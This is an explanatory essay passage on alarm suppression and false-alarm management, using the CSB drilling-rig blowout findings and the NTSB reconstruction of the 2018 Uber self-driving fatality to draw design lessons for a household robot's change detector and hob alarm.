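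Nobody knows why the drillers turned the alarms off. The CSB considers it plausible that alarms intended for drilling seemed irrelevant during other work, such as pulling pipe out of the well. It also found that most of the alarms that would have sounded were unrelated to the gas. So the system probably would not have warned the drillers effectively even if they had left it on.

The CSB recommends different sets of alarms for different operations. On this rig, that could have been as simple as disabling the alarms for the mud pits (tanks of drilling fluid) while they were not in use. Similarly, a robot's change report could leave out the plates after the robot clears the table. This is safer than making people choose between all of the warnings and none.

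The rig's owner had never carried out a rationalisation, but this does not show that the omission made a blowout more likely. According to a 2017 conference paper cited by the CSB, none of the drilling contractors studied had done one. The paper also reports 6,000 to more than 50,000 alarms a week on offshore rigs, or about 6 to 50 every ten minutes. If nearly every rig had poor alarm management, that would include nearly all those that never had a blowout. Estimating the added risk would require comparing rigs with good and bad alarm systems.

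### A delay meant to prevent false alarms

The clearest example of the danger of suppression is a crash on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software did in the last few seconds before impact.

| Time before impact | What happened |
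|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 s | The classification switched between unknown object and vehicle, then to bicycle |
| 1.2 s | The software recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 s | The delay ended, and the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator took the steering wheel |

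Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". The software held back braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car gave the operator no alert when the delay began. She was supposed to be watching the road, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she had been looking down until about a second before impact.

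The delay was only one reason the car failed to brake hard. By the time the delay began, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Removing the delay alone would have moved the alert from 0.2 to 1.2 seconds before impact, which is still very little time for someone looking at a phone.

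However, braking at once could have reduced the force of the collision. The car was travelling at 43 mph when the delay began and hit the woman at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within Uber's limits would have cut the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later let the brakes build up force more quickly, and under the new limit the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph.

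The earlier perception errors lost more time than the delay did. Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it predicted her path without using her previous positions, so it repeatedly treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane. Uber later ran the recorded data through newer software that kept this history. According to the company, the car would with it have started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

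A change detector that requires several views of an object before reporting it could make a similar mistake. If it labels the same towel "towel" in one view, "cloth" in the next and "unknown" in a third, and restarts its count whenever the label changes, the towel may never be reported. The software should therefore add up the evidence for an object at that place on the hob, whatever the label.

After the accident, Uber shortened the delay and then removed it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that, according to Uber, false alarms did not increase as a result. But by then the company was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, and it had changed much else in the software. Its experience can't show how many false alarms the delay had prevented at 45 mph, or whether removing it earlier would have made the car safer overall.

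Uber's design relied on a person to act during the second in which the software delayed its response, and the NTSB found that the company rarely checked whether its operators were paying attention. A household robot that withholds a doubtful entry has even less human backup, because often nobody is watching the hob. When the hob is hot, the robot should therefore sound its alarm before it checks again.
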